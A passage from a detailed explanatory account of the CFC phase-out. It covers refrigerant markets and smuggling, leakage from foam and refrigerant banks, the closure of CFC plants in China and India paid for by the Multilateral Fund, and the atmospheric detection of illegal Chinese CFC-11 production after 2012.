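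Hydrocarbons also work as refrigerants, but manufacturers had rejected them. The environmental group Greenpeace set out to show that manufacturers could have used them. In June 1992 it persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, an East German company close to bankruptcy, to build ten trial refrigerators without CFCs, and it promoted the design as "Greenfreeze". Germany's main manufacturers campaigned against the design, damaging their reputations, and then adopted it. By 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 percent of the German household market, a serious setback for Hoechst's plans to sell HFC-134a.

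Greenfreeze spread to Switzerland and the Nordic countries but not to the United States, where safety regulations effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators off the market and manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a. Large commercial systems, the biggest part of the refrigeration market, also stayed with HCFCs and HFCs. Greenfreeze therefore supports Falkner's argument more strongly for household refrigerators than for supermarket cooling systems, which hold far more gas and would be more dangerous if that gas were flammable.

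The number of users does not explain which sectors moved away from CFCs first. Billions of spray cans changed propellant within a few years because each company that filled them could make the change for all its customers, who did not have to install or repair anything. Refrigerator makers could also make the change for their customers, but only in new machines. Kendall and colleagues warned in 1978 that existing refrigeration equipment normally lasted a long time and that owners could not easily convert it.

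### How a limit on production reached the users

Governments didn't have to inspect most CFC users, because a cap on production makes CFCs scarce and raises their price. Each group of users switches to an alternative when the price rises above what it is willing to pay.

| User | Tonnes wanted | Highest price it would pay ($ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol fillers | 40 | 1 |
| Circuit-board makers | 20 | 4 |
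| Refrigerator makers | 25 | 10 |
| Repairers of existing machines | 15 | 50 |

If the government cuts production to 60 tonnes, the price rises above $1 and the aerosol fillers stop buying. At 40 tonnes it rises above $4 and the circuit-board makers stop too. At 15 tonnes only the repairers still buy, at a price between $10 and $50. The regulator checks only the factories, yet the gas goes to the users who would find it hardest to replace.

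The real sequence was similar, but price was only part of the reason. European aerosol fillers switched from CFCs early because competitors were advertising safer sprays. Refrigerator makers spent very little on the gas in each appliance, so the prospect of losing their supply probably did more than the price to make them redesign their products.

The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel concluded in TEAP (2024) that the price and availability of newly made refrigerant have the greatest influence on whether people repair leaks and recover used gas. It also warned that high prices may encourage illegal production and trade.

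### Smuggled CFC-12 and old cars

In the example above, a complete ban would leave repairers willing to pay up to $50 a kilogram for gas that nobody could legally make. American motorists were in a similar position in the 1990s. Car air conditioners ran on CFC-12 until manufacturers switched to HFC-134a in the first half of the decade, so tens of millions of cars still needed CFC-12 when US production ended. Each air conditioner holds less than a kilogram, but it leaks and needs refilling.

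Legal CFC-12 cost roughly $9 a pound in 1994, including the US tax on CFCs. A two-pound refill for a car air conditioner cost about $18, while converting the system to HFC-134a could cost hundreds of dollars. Most owners had good reason to keep buying CFC-12 even if its price rose several times over. Smugglers could undercut legal sellers by not paying the tax, which came to about $130 on a standard 30-pound cylinder.

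Smugglers had plenty of CFCs to buy because developing countries could still make them legally and Russia kept producing them after the 1996 deadline for industrial countries. Some smugglers labelled new gas as recycled because the import rules for recycled gas were looser. Others declared that a cargo was passing through an American port to another country, then sold it in the United States. In the mid-1990s officials in Miami described CFCs as the port's most lucrative contraband after cocaine.

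Dealers could still legally sell CFC-12 that companies had made before the ban or recovered from old equipment, so a cylinder in a garage was not in itself evidence of a crime. Customs officers had to find individual false declarations among thousands of shipments. The market shrank as drivers scrapped their old cars or had them converted to use other refrigerants.

HCFCs now have a similar group of remaining buyers. In 2024, repair and maintenance of cooling equipment accounted for 58 percent of HCFC consumption in Article 5 countries, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group (EIA, 2025). Excluding China, which still manufactures a lot of equipment containing HCFCs, the share was 94 percent.

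### How a bank forms and leaks

Owners notice when a car air conditioner leaks because it stops cooling, but insulating foam leaks without anyone noticing. To make rigid foam, a manufacturer mixes a liquid such as CFC-11 into plastic that is about to set. The liquid turns to gas and forms bubbles, and the plastic hardens around them into closed cells. The trapped gas conducts heat poorly, so it improves the insulation while it stays there.

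How quickly a gas escapes depends on its use. *Production and Atmospheric Release*, the CFC producers' joint accounts, available from the secretariat of the UN climate treaty (UNFCCC), assumes that half the CFC-11 in an aerosol escapes in the year of manufacture and the rest the next year. Open-cell foam, the soft kind in cushions, loses 83 percent in the first year. Closed-cell foam loses 3.66 percent of its remaining gas each year. Refrigeration lies in between, and systems that need regular refilling lose roughly 10 to 20 percent a year.

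Researchers calculate a bank by repeating the same sum for each year:

gas in the bank at the end of the year = (1 − *r*) × gas in the bank a year earlier + (1 − *d*) × new production

The year's emissions are *r* times the old bank plus *d* times the new production, where *r* is the share of the old bank that leaks during the year and *d* is the share of new production that escapes almost immediately.

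According to the producers' accounts, closed-cell foam made with their CFC-11 held 926,900 tonnes of it at the end of 1999. In 2000 about 34,000 tonnes (3.66 percent) leaked out and foam makers added about 6,000 tonnes, which left 899,100 tonnes. The companies made only 9,900 tonnes of CFC-11 that year, but their past and present products released 44,800 tonnes, more than four times as much.

If foam makers had added nothing after 2000, the bank would have shrunk by 3.66 percent each year:

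| Years after 2000 | Gas left in foam (tonnes) | Leak over the next year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 899,000 | 32,900 |
| 10 | 619,000 | 22,700 |
| 20 | 427,000 | 15,600 |
| 50 | 139,000 | 5,100 |

After a survey of foams, the compilers adopted a constant leak rate at which half the gas escapes in about 19 years, and half of what remains in the next 19. Actual leaks are less regular, because demolishing a building or shredding a refrigerator breaks the foam open. The compilers warned that the rate was more reliable over the long term than in any particular year.

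### How much gas remains

Nobody can measure a bank directly. One method takes all the gas that companies have reported making and subtracts the amount that has escaped, which scientists infer from the gas's concentration in the air. Small errors have large effects on the result. If companies reported making 9 million tonnes and 8 million have escaped, the estimated bank is 1 million tonnes. If they actually made 5 percent more than they reported, the bank is 1.45 million tonnes, or 45 percent larger. The other method adds up equipment sales and applies a leak rate to each type, so its accuracy depends on the sales records and leak rates.

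Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020) combined the two methods in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate*. They simulated many possible histories of production and leakage and gave the most weight to those that best fitted the emissions inferred from air measurements. They estimated that companies had made about 13 percent more CFC-11 than earlier assessments assumed, and that the CFC-11 and CFC-12 banks were larger than international assessments had suggested. The World Meteorological Organization's 2018 assessment, for example, had treated the CFC-12 bank as already empty.

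The study's projections imply that about 1.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-12 will leak from the banks between 2020 and 2100, with a warming effect equivalent to about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The study projected that chlorine and similar ozone-destroying gases over Antarctica would return to their 1980 level in 2080 if the banks kept leaking, in 2074 if governments had destroyed them all in 2020, and in 2067 if they had done so in 2000. The researchers acknowledge that complete destruction is unrealistic, so these dates show the most that governments could have gained.

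In *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) inferred how long CFCs survive in the air instead of taking the figure from other studies. They concluded that the gases break down sooner than scientists had thought, so more must be escaping to account for the measured concentrations. They estimated that between 2014 and 2016 banks released about 54,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 43,000 tonnes of CFC-12 a year, roughly 70 percent of total emissions of each gas.

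Emissions that did not come from old equipment included CFC-11 from illegal factories in China. Leaks from old equipment do not break the Montreal Protocol, but unreported production does. An error in the estimated bank, the amount of gas left in old equipment, can therefore hide illegal production or suggest it where there is none. For CFC-12, researchers estimated that about 18,000 tonnes of emissions a year could not be attributed to banks, but their range of uncertainty included zero.

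*Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to other gases. CFC-11, mostly in foam, and HCFC-22, mostly in refrigeration and air conditioning, each accounted for 36 percent of the banks' warming potential, and CFC-12 for 14 percent. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, accounted for 46 percent of the banks' potential to destroy ozone, as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12 combined.

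TEAP (2026) describes a newer model that provides an independent check because it uses only production records and measured leak rates, without adjusting them to match atmospheric measurements. When researchers tested it on HCFC-141b, another gas used to make foam, its results followed the trend in observed emissions until 2017 and then diverged. Either an unreported source has appeared since then, or the model has a flaw that did not show in earlier years.

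### What recovery and destruction would cost

A bank can be a second control point if most of the gas is in a few large containers, but much of it is not. An industrial chiller can hold more than 100 kilograms of refrigerant, while a household refrigerator holds less than one. TEAP reported in 2024 that technicians recover gas from discarded chillers in the European Union and the United States. They also recover it from discarded household appliances in the EU, where the law has required it since 2002, but generally not in the United States.

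TEAP attributes part of the problem to the number of people involved, because enforcement has to cover equipment owners, distributors and independent contractors. Recovering gas also takes a technician's time, so payment for the gas has to exceed what the technician could earn on another job. Reuse is most common where the gas rarely changes owners, as in car workshops or companies with many refrigeration units. Countries have an incentive to encourage reuse because reused gas does not count towards their consumption limits.

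Destroying the gas costs $2 to $3 a kilogram in a large commercial incinerator and more than $20 in some small plants. TEAP estimates that 225,000 tonnes of unwanted ozone-depleting gases and HFCs could be available each year from 2024 to 2030, and destroying it all would cost about $675 million a year at $3 a kilogram. One tonne of CFC-11 warms the climate as much as about 4,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $2 to $20 a kilogram, destroying CFC-11 costs roughly 40 cents to $4.30 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, which is cheap compared with most ways of cutting emissions. But these figures leave out the cost of finding, extracting and transporting the gas, and TEAP has not yet been able to assess the cost-effectiveness of the whole process.

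TEAP estimates that better handling of refrigerants, from preventing leaks to destroying used gas, could avoid HCFC and HFC emissions equivalent to about 39 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2025 and 2050. This estimate covers cooling equipment and heat pumps, and most of the benefit comes from gases that replaced CFCs, so it cannot be compared directly with the 9 billion tonnes from CFC banks.

Scarcity can lead people to recover gas from old equipment when it is easy to collect, as has happened with halon 1301. Aircraft still rely on this fire-extinguishing gas to protect their engines and cargo holds, and TEAP expects supplies to run out around 2035, give or take four years. The gas is stored in metal cylinders and has become so valuable that shipowners remove it from old vessels before scrapping them, and thieves steal it on the way to the breaking yards. Shipbreakers in Bangladesh and India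 reported only 22 tonnes over three years, although an earlier estimate put the potential supply from scrapped ships worldwide at 200 to 300 tonnes a year.

Foam has little resale value, so its collection has to be funded in other ways. Some governments make producers or importers pay, which puts the cost on a small number of firms. TEAP reports that such schemes have raised recovery in some countries. Carbon markets are another source of money. In December 2025 Verra, an American organisation that certifies carbon credits, extended its rules for destroying ozone-depleting gases to cover HFCs. TEAP's fire-protection experts worry that the credits could lead companies to destroy HFCs that others could have reused in fire-suppression systems.

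The treaty's Multilateral Fund also began paying Article 5 countries in December 2022 to inventory their banks and plan how to manage them, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Lifecycle refrigerant management*. Recovering the gas isn't always worthwhile. Foam in a building that is still in use saves energy, and removing it early could do more harm to the climate than the leaks. After demolition, burying the foam carefully lets soil microbes break down some of the gas, while shredding releases it. TEAP expects that by 2040 most of the remaining HCFC-141b will be in spray foam and insulating panels in buildings, where it will probably cost more to recover than gas from refrigerators.

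## CFC production in China, India and South Korea

Smugglers could supply American garages with CFC-12 in the 1990s partly because factories in Asia still made CFCs legally. Western producers had barely counted these factories in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's 1981 accounts, which put Chinese output at zero, left out South Korea and included only two Indian firms, Navin Fluorine and Agis Chemical Industries. Together, the two firms made an estimated 1,300 tonnes.

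The figure of zero for Chinese production in 1981 was a guess. According to the World Bank (2014), China's consumption of ozone-depleting substances grew by more than 12 percent a year from 1986 and reached 87,600 tons in 1997. At 12 percent growth, consumption in 1986 would have been about 25,000 tons. China imported part of that, and officials in the late 1980s described most of the country's producers as newly created, so Chinese output in 1981 was probably small but not zero.

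### How many producers there were

By 1997 China was the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting substances, making 95,800 tons a year, including halons and solvents. CFC output alone peaked at 55,000 tonnes in 1998, according to UN News' *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants as part of UN initiative*. Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* puts China's share of world production of ozone-depleting substances at 34 percent in 1997. That share had risen partly because Western plants closed, which shrank the world total.

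According to a UNEP statement that Global Policy Forum reproduced in 2007, China had by then closed 31 CFC and halon factories, and six were still running. China therefore had about 37 such factories when the closures began, not all of which made CFCs. India had four CFC producers by the end of the 1990s: SRF, Navin Fluorine, Gujarat Fluorochemicals and Chemplast. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) puts their combined output at 23,000 tonnes, about 17 times the 1981 estimate.

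| Country and year | Producers | CFC output (tonnes a year) | Average per producer (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1986 | 5 firms | 328,800 | 65,800 |
| India, about 1999 | 4 firms | 23,000 | 5,750 |
| China, 1998 | At most 37 factories | 55,000 | At least 1,500 |

The American row counts Racon and Pennwalt as separate firms, though they later came under one French owner. The comparison is rough because the American and Indian figures count firms, while the Chinese figure counts factories. Still, the average Chinese factory made a small fraction of what an American producer made.

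South Korea was a smaller producer. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Ozone layer issues* puts the combined output of India and South Korea at about 15,000 tonnes in 2007. That figure is probably out of date, because by 2007 the treaty required developing countries to cut CFC production to 85 percent below their 1995–97 average, which would have limited India to about 3,500 tonnes. If the figure dates from 2005, when the required cut was 50 percent, India could have made about 11,500 tonnes and South Korea the other 3,500.

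### Why new firms could enter

A company needed little technical knowledge to make CFCs. It reacted carbon tetrachloride, a common industrial chemical, with hydrogen fluoride:

- CFC-11: CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl
- CFC-12: CCl₄ + 2HF → CCl₂F₂ + 2HCl

American chemists patented the process for making CFCs around 1930, and the patents expired decades before the treaty. Hydrogen fluoride comes from the mineral fluorspar, which China mines in large quantities. A small plant could therefore serve a local market without a licence from DuPont or anyone else.

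Demand was also growing quickly. Household refrigerators, fire protection and foam were among China's fastest-growing industries in the first half of the 1990s, when its economy grew by about 12 percent a year. CFCs cost only $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram in 1987. That year, a team of experts convened by the EPA estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. A refrigerator maker in a poor country therefore had no commercial reason to choose the substitutes.

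The treaty left room for this growth by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have consumed roughly 330,000 tonnes a year and still qualified. That is about as much as American producers made in 1986. India's limit was about 240,000 tonnes. South Korea had about 42 million people, so its limit was only about 13,000 tonnes, which a country with a large electronics industry could easily exceed.

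The later deadlines also gave Asian producers new customers. Chinese exports of CFCs and halons, mostly to South-East Asia, rose after industrial countries stopped making them in the mid-1990s. The treaty may also have encouraged expansion by basing each developing country's limits on its 1995–97 average. A country that built more plants before 1997 could legally make more CFCs afterwards. This gave governments a reason to delay closures, although China's growth in those years was also due to its expanding economy.

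### Why China, India and South Korea joined

The treaty's ban on trade with non-parties affected the three countries as buyers of CFCs and as exporters of goods. In 1991 imports supplied 40 percent of the CFCs China used. From January 1993 parties could no longer export CFCs to most non-parties, so as a non-party China would have lost nearly all of that supply, and its own factories could not meet demand.

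The ban would also have closed export markets for refrigerators and air conditioners. McDonald notes that the parties had agreed to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, possibly including televisions, video recorders and computers. They later decided that this was not feasible, but until then it was a serious threat to South Korea, which exported large amounts of electronics and joined the protocol in 1992.

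Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the Montreal Protocol. The Ministry of Chemical Industry, whose factories made the CFCs, feared that imported substitutes would ruin plants that had only just opened. The State Planning Commission thought the country lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator makers that bought the CFCs, wanted to join because those companies could not otherwise export to countries that had joined.

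In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked its environmental agency to weigh the costs and benefits of joining the Montreal Protocol. The ministries agreed that China should not sign until the protocol guaranteed financial and technical help. In 1989 Chinese delegates proposed an international fund at a meeting in Helsinki. India supported the idea, and both countries argued that richer countries had done most of the damage to the ozone layer and should pay to repair it. They had bargaining power because they could expand CFC production. Governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990, China ratified the revised protocol in June 1991, and India followed in 1992.

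Zhao and Ortolano conclude that the Fund was the main reason China joined and complied. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with officials, many of whom had reason to emphasise the Fund's importance because their agency managed its money and gained staff, equipment and foreign travel from it. Yet China did hold out until the Fund existed, even though it already faced the trade ban. The threat of lost trade made staying out costly, but it was not enough without the Fund to make joining affordable.

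The treaty also affected some factories in developing countries through their owners. Andersen and colleagues note that many of the factories using ozone-depleting substances there belonged to multinational companies that had headquarters in countries already in the treaty, or made goods for export to those countries. This applied less to CFC producers in China and India, which were mostly domestic firms.

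### Bargaining over the substitutes

Developing countries wanted to make the substitutes themselves and to get help paying for them. The 1990 revisions to the treaty required parties to take "every practicable step" to transfer the technology under "fair and most favourable conditions". But the technology belonged to a few chemical companies that had just spent heavily to develop it, not to the governments that signed the revisions.

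Much of the bargaining concerned HFC-134a. Chemists had known the compound for decades, so patents mostly covered methods of making it and the lubricating oils that worked with it. Indian law at the time allowed patents on chemical processes but not on the compounds themselves. An Indian firm could therefore legally make HFC-134a if it found its own method, but it lacked the know-how to run a plant efficiently.

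When an Indian producer tried to buy that know-how, the Western supplier asked for about $25 million, several times what Indian industry thought it was worth. The supplier would consider other terms if it could take a majority stake in a joint venture or if the Indian company limited its exports. They did not reach a deal, and SRF eventually developed its own process with help from a government laboratory, years after DuPont and ICI had started selling the gas.

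South Korean companies also had trouble obtaining licences. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a state research body, began developing CFC substitutes for domestic firms to manufacture. South Korea could afford this research more easily than most developing countries and took no money from the Multilateral Fund. China also developed its own processes, and its factories later became the world's largest source of HFCs.

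This bargaining was harder for the buyers because few companies owned the technology. The Fund's rules allowed it to pay for patents and royalties, but it could not make a company sell at a price the buyer thought fair, and a buyer refused by one company had few others to ask. The suppliers wanted limits on exports because they had a legitimate concern that a licensee with cheap labour and its own fluorspar could soon undercut them in other markets.

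But many users did not need the patented gases. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15 percent of the uses that once relied on ozone-depleting substances had switched to HFCs or other fluorinated chemicals. In the other cases, users had moved to different products and processes, reduced leaks, or given up inessential uses. China had fewer than 40 refrigerator makers, and by July 1998, 27 of them had qualified for an official environmental label by cutting or eliminating CFCs. Some wanted the label for exports to Europe, and others expected it to help sales at home. The refusal to license HFC-134a probably harmed the Indian and Korean chemical companies more than it delayed the phase-out.

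### Why China stopped funding one factory at a time

The Multilateral Fund began by paying individual companies, mostly users of CFCs, to change their equipment. This did not reduce total CFC use in China, because other companies were opening or expanding as some converted, and existing producers could keep supplying the new demand. In 1996 China's production of ozone-depleting substances exceeded its voluntary target by 94 percent, and consumption exceeded its target by 65 percent.

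The government also had poor information. The environmental agency relied on reports from industrial ministries, which often submitted them late and had a reason to overstate consumption because higher figures could bring more money from the Fund. The agency left out the local environmental bureaus that normally enforce Chinese pollution rules. More than 1,000 small foam manufacturers received no money, and many did not know that the Fund or the limits existed.

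From 1997 the agency had local bureaus collect data and inspect factories, so it could compare their figures with those of the ministries. It also began to ask the Fund to finance entire sectors. Under a sector agreement, China promised to lower its total each year and received each year's payment only if it met the target. One of these sectors was CFC production, where a limit on a few dozen factories would reduce the supply to the 1,000 foam makers without anyone having to find them.

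### The closure agreements

In 1999 the Fund's Executive Committee, in which developing and industrial countries have equal numbers of seats, approved $150 million to close all of China's CFC plants over ten years. The environmental news site edie reported that the deal included training for local environmental officials. Later that year, at a meeting in Beijing, the committee agreed to pay India $82 million. The parties reached this figure after four years of argument, according to Down To Earth. The table gives each amount in dollars per tonne of annual output, using 23,000 tonnes for India and Down To Earth's figure of 50,000 tonnes for China.

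| Offer or agreement | Total ($ million) | Per tonne of annual output ($) |
|---|---|---|
| India's first request | 250 | 10,900 |
| World Bank estimate for India | 179 | 7,800 |
| India's reduced request | 101 | 4,400 |
| Most that donors would pay India before the final deal | 59 | 2,600 |
| India's agreement | 82 | 3,600 |
| China's agreement | 150 | 3,000 |

India was to receive $82 million, about 19 percent more per tonne than China. At China's rate it would have received $69 million. India was to get $12 million immediately, $22 million over the next two years and $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. Spreading out the payments let the donors hold back money if India missed a target. According to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*, the World Bank managed the project, and the money compensated the producers for staying within agreed annual ceilings.

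These closure payments were low compared with the value of the business. China received $3 per kilogram of annual output, roughly two years of sales at 1987 prices. The American tax in 1994 was about $9.60 a kilogram, so one year's tax on the same amount of gas would have been about three times the closure payment.

The cost per tonne of CFCs avoided was lower still, because a closed plant would otherwise have run for many years. If China would have kept making 50,000 tonnes a year without the agreement, and instead cut output evenly to zero over ten years, the agreement prevented about 250,000 tonnes in that decade, at $600 a tonne. If all of this had been CFC-11, the cost would have been about 13 cents per tonne of CO2-equivalent. The estimate leaves out the cost to users, who also had to change their equipment. The Fund gave China $440 million for all sectors under the project that included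 the factory closures, and producers received about a third of it. China had also already promised to stop by 2010, so some of these reductions might have happened without the payment.

### How China chose which plants to close

The government issued production quotas and cut the total each year. A factory could use its quota or sell it, either to another producer or back to the government. Each year the environmental agency also invited companies to bid for closure money by stating how much they would stop making and the price per kilogram. It accepted the cheapest offers until that year's money ran out.

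Suppose the agency has 80 million yuan. Plant A offers to close 1,000 tonnes of capacity at 15 yuan a kilogram, Plant B 2,000 tonnes at 20 yuan, Plant C 1,000 tonnes at 25 yuan and Plant D 3,000 tonnes at 40 yuan. The agency accepts the offers from A, B and C, spending all 80 million yuan to close 4,000 tonnes. Plant D stays open for now. A flat rate of 25 yuan, the lowest that would attract all three, would have cost 100 million yuan for the same closures.

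Zhao and Ortolano argue that competition led companies to bid close to their true costs. This is likely only with enough bidders, because a company that is paid what it bids has a reason to bid above its cost, up to the highest price it expects the agency to accept. With four producers, as in India, the companies could guess one another's costs or agree on prices. China's larger number of small plants made the bidding more competitive, and the shrinking quotas put pressure on factories that asked for too much. Zhao and Ortolano credit the quotas and bidding with much of the fall in CFC output that began in 1999. They also note that these closures finished on time, whereas earlier projects had typically run late.

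Inspectors had to confirm that each company did what it had been paid to do. The World Bank reports that China verified the results in every sector and certified the dismantling of old equipment. Dismantling mattered because the owner of a closed plant could otherwise have restarted it when CFC prices rose. At plants that were still operating, inspectors could compare reported output with raw material purchases. Making a tonne of CFC-12 takes at least 1.27 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, and a tonne of CFC-11 at least 1.12, so inspectors could question a factory that bought far more than its reported output required.

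CFC factories could often switch to making other chemicals. A plant that makes CFCs from carbon tetrachloride can make HCFC-22 from chloroform with fairly small changes. Switching reduced the owners' losses but left some capacity for making CFCs in plants with a legal purpose.

On 1 July 2007 China closed five of its six remaining CFC plants at a ceremony near Shanghai, two and a half years before the treaty deadline. UN News reports that this left annual output of about 550 tonnes, or 1 percent of the 1998 peak. The International Institute of Refrigeration says this output was for asthma inhalers. The World Bank counts all six plants as closed, perhaps because it treats the inhaler supply as an exemption. India stopped making CFCs for general use in August 2008, 17 months early. South Korea had until 2010 to stop.

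The use of CFCs in inhalers delayed a complete end to production. In 2009 the parties asked the Fund to consider reopening its agreements with China and India so that the two countries could make pharmaceutical-grade CFCs. The Fund changed both agreements in April 2010, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010).

In 2013 the Fund used a similar arrangement for HCFCs, offering China $95 million over four years to start closing and dismantling production lines. UNEP (2013) says that plants receiving money could not switch to making HCFCs as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals), a use the treaty does not limit. The Fund would verify progress before making further payments and deduct any interest China earned on the money. The World Bank expected the $95 million to cut production by 47,000 tons by 2015, at about $2,000 a ton.

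### Whether the new producers were still concentrated

As production spread to Asia, CFC makers became more numerous and smaller on average, but by the 2000s there were still few enough for governments to list every known plant and pay its owner to close it. A statement in the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014) calls phasing out production "the most effective way to achieve elimination". The World Bank managed many of these projects and had an interest in praising them, but the contrast between 37 factories and more than 1,000 small foam makers supports the claim.

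The negotiations involved even fewer parties than there were producers. The Fund's committee negotiated with one government at a time, and each government dealt with its own companies. China could choose which factories to close each year without reopening the international agreement. Even so, India and its donors took four years to agree on a price, which fits the evidence from American oil fields that small groups can spend years arguing about shares.

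This form of concentration was less secure than DuPont's had been because CFCs are simple to make. DuPont, which produced half of American CFCs in 1986, had a reputation to protect, while a newcomer in Asia needed only common raw materials and a small reactor. China had early rules to keep out new producers, but the agency enforced them poorly before 1997. Closing the known plants also made it more profitable to open a hidden one, as some operators in China later did.

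## Illegal CFC-11 production in China, 2012 to 2019

By 2010 every country had reported that it had stopped making CFCs for general use, but some Chinese foam makers still wanted CFC-11. Within about three years, hidden producers were making it in quantities comparable to the output of China's legal CFC industry at its peak. China did not include this gas in its reports to the treaty secretariat, and scientists found it by measuring the air.

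### The slowdown in the atmosphere

Two networks measure CFCs far from cities and factories, at places such as Hawaii, Tasmania and the South Pole. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs one, and research institutes in several countries run the other, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment. Both networks report CFC-11 concentrations in parts per trillion (ppt), the number of CFC-11 molecules in a trillion molecules of air.

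The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 peaked at about 265 ppt around 1994 and then declined. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that it fell by 2.1 ppt a year from 2002 to 2012 but by only 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Earlier projections had shown the decline speeding up, on the assumption that production had stopped and old foam had less gas left to release.

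Researchers can work out emissions from these measurements because they know roughly how fast the gas disappears:

1. They measure the average concentration in remote air and how much it changed over the year.
2. They estimate how much CFC-11 sunlight destroyed. A molecule lasts about 55 years on average, so about one fifty-fifth of the gas disappears each year.
3. They add the two figures. The change is negative when the concentration falls.
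4. They convert the result into tonnes.

In symbols, with *G* for the amount of gas in the air and *τ* for its lifetime:

emissions = change in *G* + *G* / *τ*

The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air, so 1 ppt is 1.8 × 10⁸ moles of CFC-11. Each mole weighs 137 grams, so 1 ppt is about 24,700 tonnes.

The table applies the formula to approximate concentrations and rates of change from Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*. The last column gives estimates from full atmospheric models, taken from Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*.

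| Period | Concentration (ppt) | Change a year (ppt) | Destroyed a year (ppt) | Emitted a year (ppt) | Emitted a year (tonnes) | Published estimate (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 240 | −2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 59,000 | 56,000 |
| 2014–2018 | 230 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 77,000 | 69,000 |
| 2019 | 226 | −1.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62,000 | 52,000 |

The simple sum gives higher figures partly because CFC-11 is less concentrated in the stratosphere than in the surface air that the stations sample. The published models account for this and for year-to-year changes in the winds.

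The atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11 is the most uncertain number in the calculation, with estimates ranging from 43 to 67 years. A lifetime of 43 years gives emissions of 88,000 tonnes a year for 2008–2012, and a lifetime of 67 years gives 39,000. But the calculated increase between 2008–2012 and 2014–2018 is between 16,000 and 19,000 tonnes a year for any lifetime in that range. Scientists could therefore be much surer that emissions had risen than of their exact level.

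The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres also suggested that emissions had risen. Most CFC-11 escapes in the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so higher emissions widen the difference. It grew from 1.8 ppt in 2012 to 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017.

### Other explanations for the rise

A change in air circulation could also slow the decline, by altering how much air from the stratosphere, where CFCs break down, returns to the surface. Montzka and colleagues simulated this in 2018 and found that it might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but their simulations reproduced the wider gap between the hemispheres only when emissions rose. After correcting for the winds in more detail, Montzka and colleagues still found in 2021 that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 7,000.

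Leaks from old foam were a more plausible alternative explanation, but the share of gas leaking each year would have had to double in about 15 years. Demolition might have released extra gas, but that should have happened first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s. Air measurements instead showed American emissions falling between 2008 and 2014.

Samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that the extra CFC-11 came from eastern Asia. Every autumn, air from that region reaches the observatory with traces of industrial gases such as HCFC-22. After 2012, CFC-11 levels in the samples began to rise and fall with those gases. The 2018 paper concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

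### What the foam makers said

In June 2018, UN Environment (2018) acknowledged investigations by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency that pointed to CFC-11 use at eight factories in China. The next month, the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Blowing It* (2018) gave evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Company executives told the agency's undercover investigators that the practice was common across the industry. Laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies the agency had investigated.

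Foam makers had a commercial reason to use CFC-11, which made good insulation and was cheaper than HCFC-141b, the legal alternative. The treaty also froze developing countries' use of HCFCs in 2013, the year the extra CFC-11 emissions first appeared. Tighter limits on HCFCs may have helped revive demand for CFC-11, though the timing doesn't prove it.

According to Firstpost, an Indian news site, one of the companies bought its CFCs from unlicensed factories with "shady" operations in Inner Mongolia and hid the chemicals from customs officers. Others said they made the gas themselves, and one source claimed that its factories could produce 40 tonnes a day. Traders said that exporters labelled CFCs as HFCs.

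A capacity of 40 tonnes a day is 14,600 tonnes a year. The Montreal Protocol's technical panel, TEAP, estimated that illegal producers were making 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, so three to five operations of that size could have made it all. Nobody has confirmed the salesman's claim, and it may be exaggerated. But if it was roughly right, illegal production may have been as concentrated as American production was in 1986. Regulation was difficult because the regulator did not know where the plants were.

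### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Stations in Hawaii cannot show which province a gas came from, but two closer stations could. One is at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and the other is on Hateruma, a small island in southern Japan. They record the background concentration when the wind blows from the open ocean, and spikes above it when the wind carries pollution from the mainland. At Gosan, some of these spikes reached 50 to 70 ppt above the background between 2013 and 2017.

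A single spike could come from a large source far away or a small one nearby. Researchers use weather data to calculate how strongly emissions from each area would affect the station each day, then look for the pattern of emissions that best fits the measurements.

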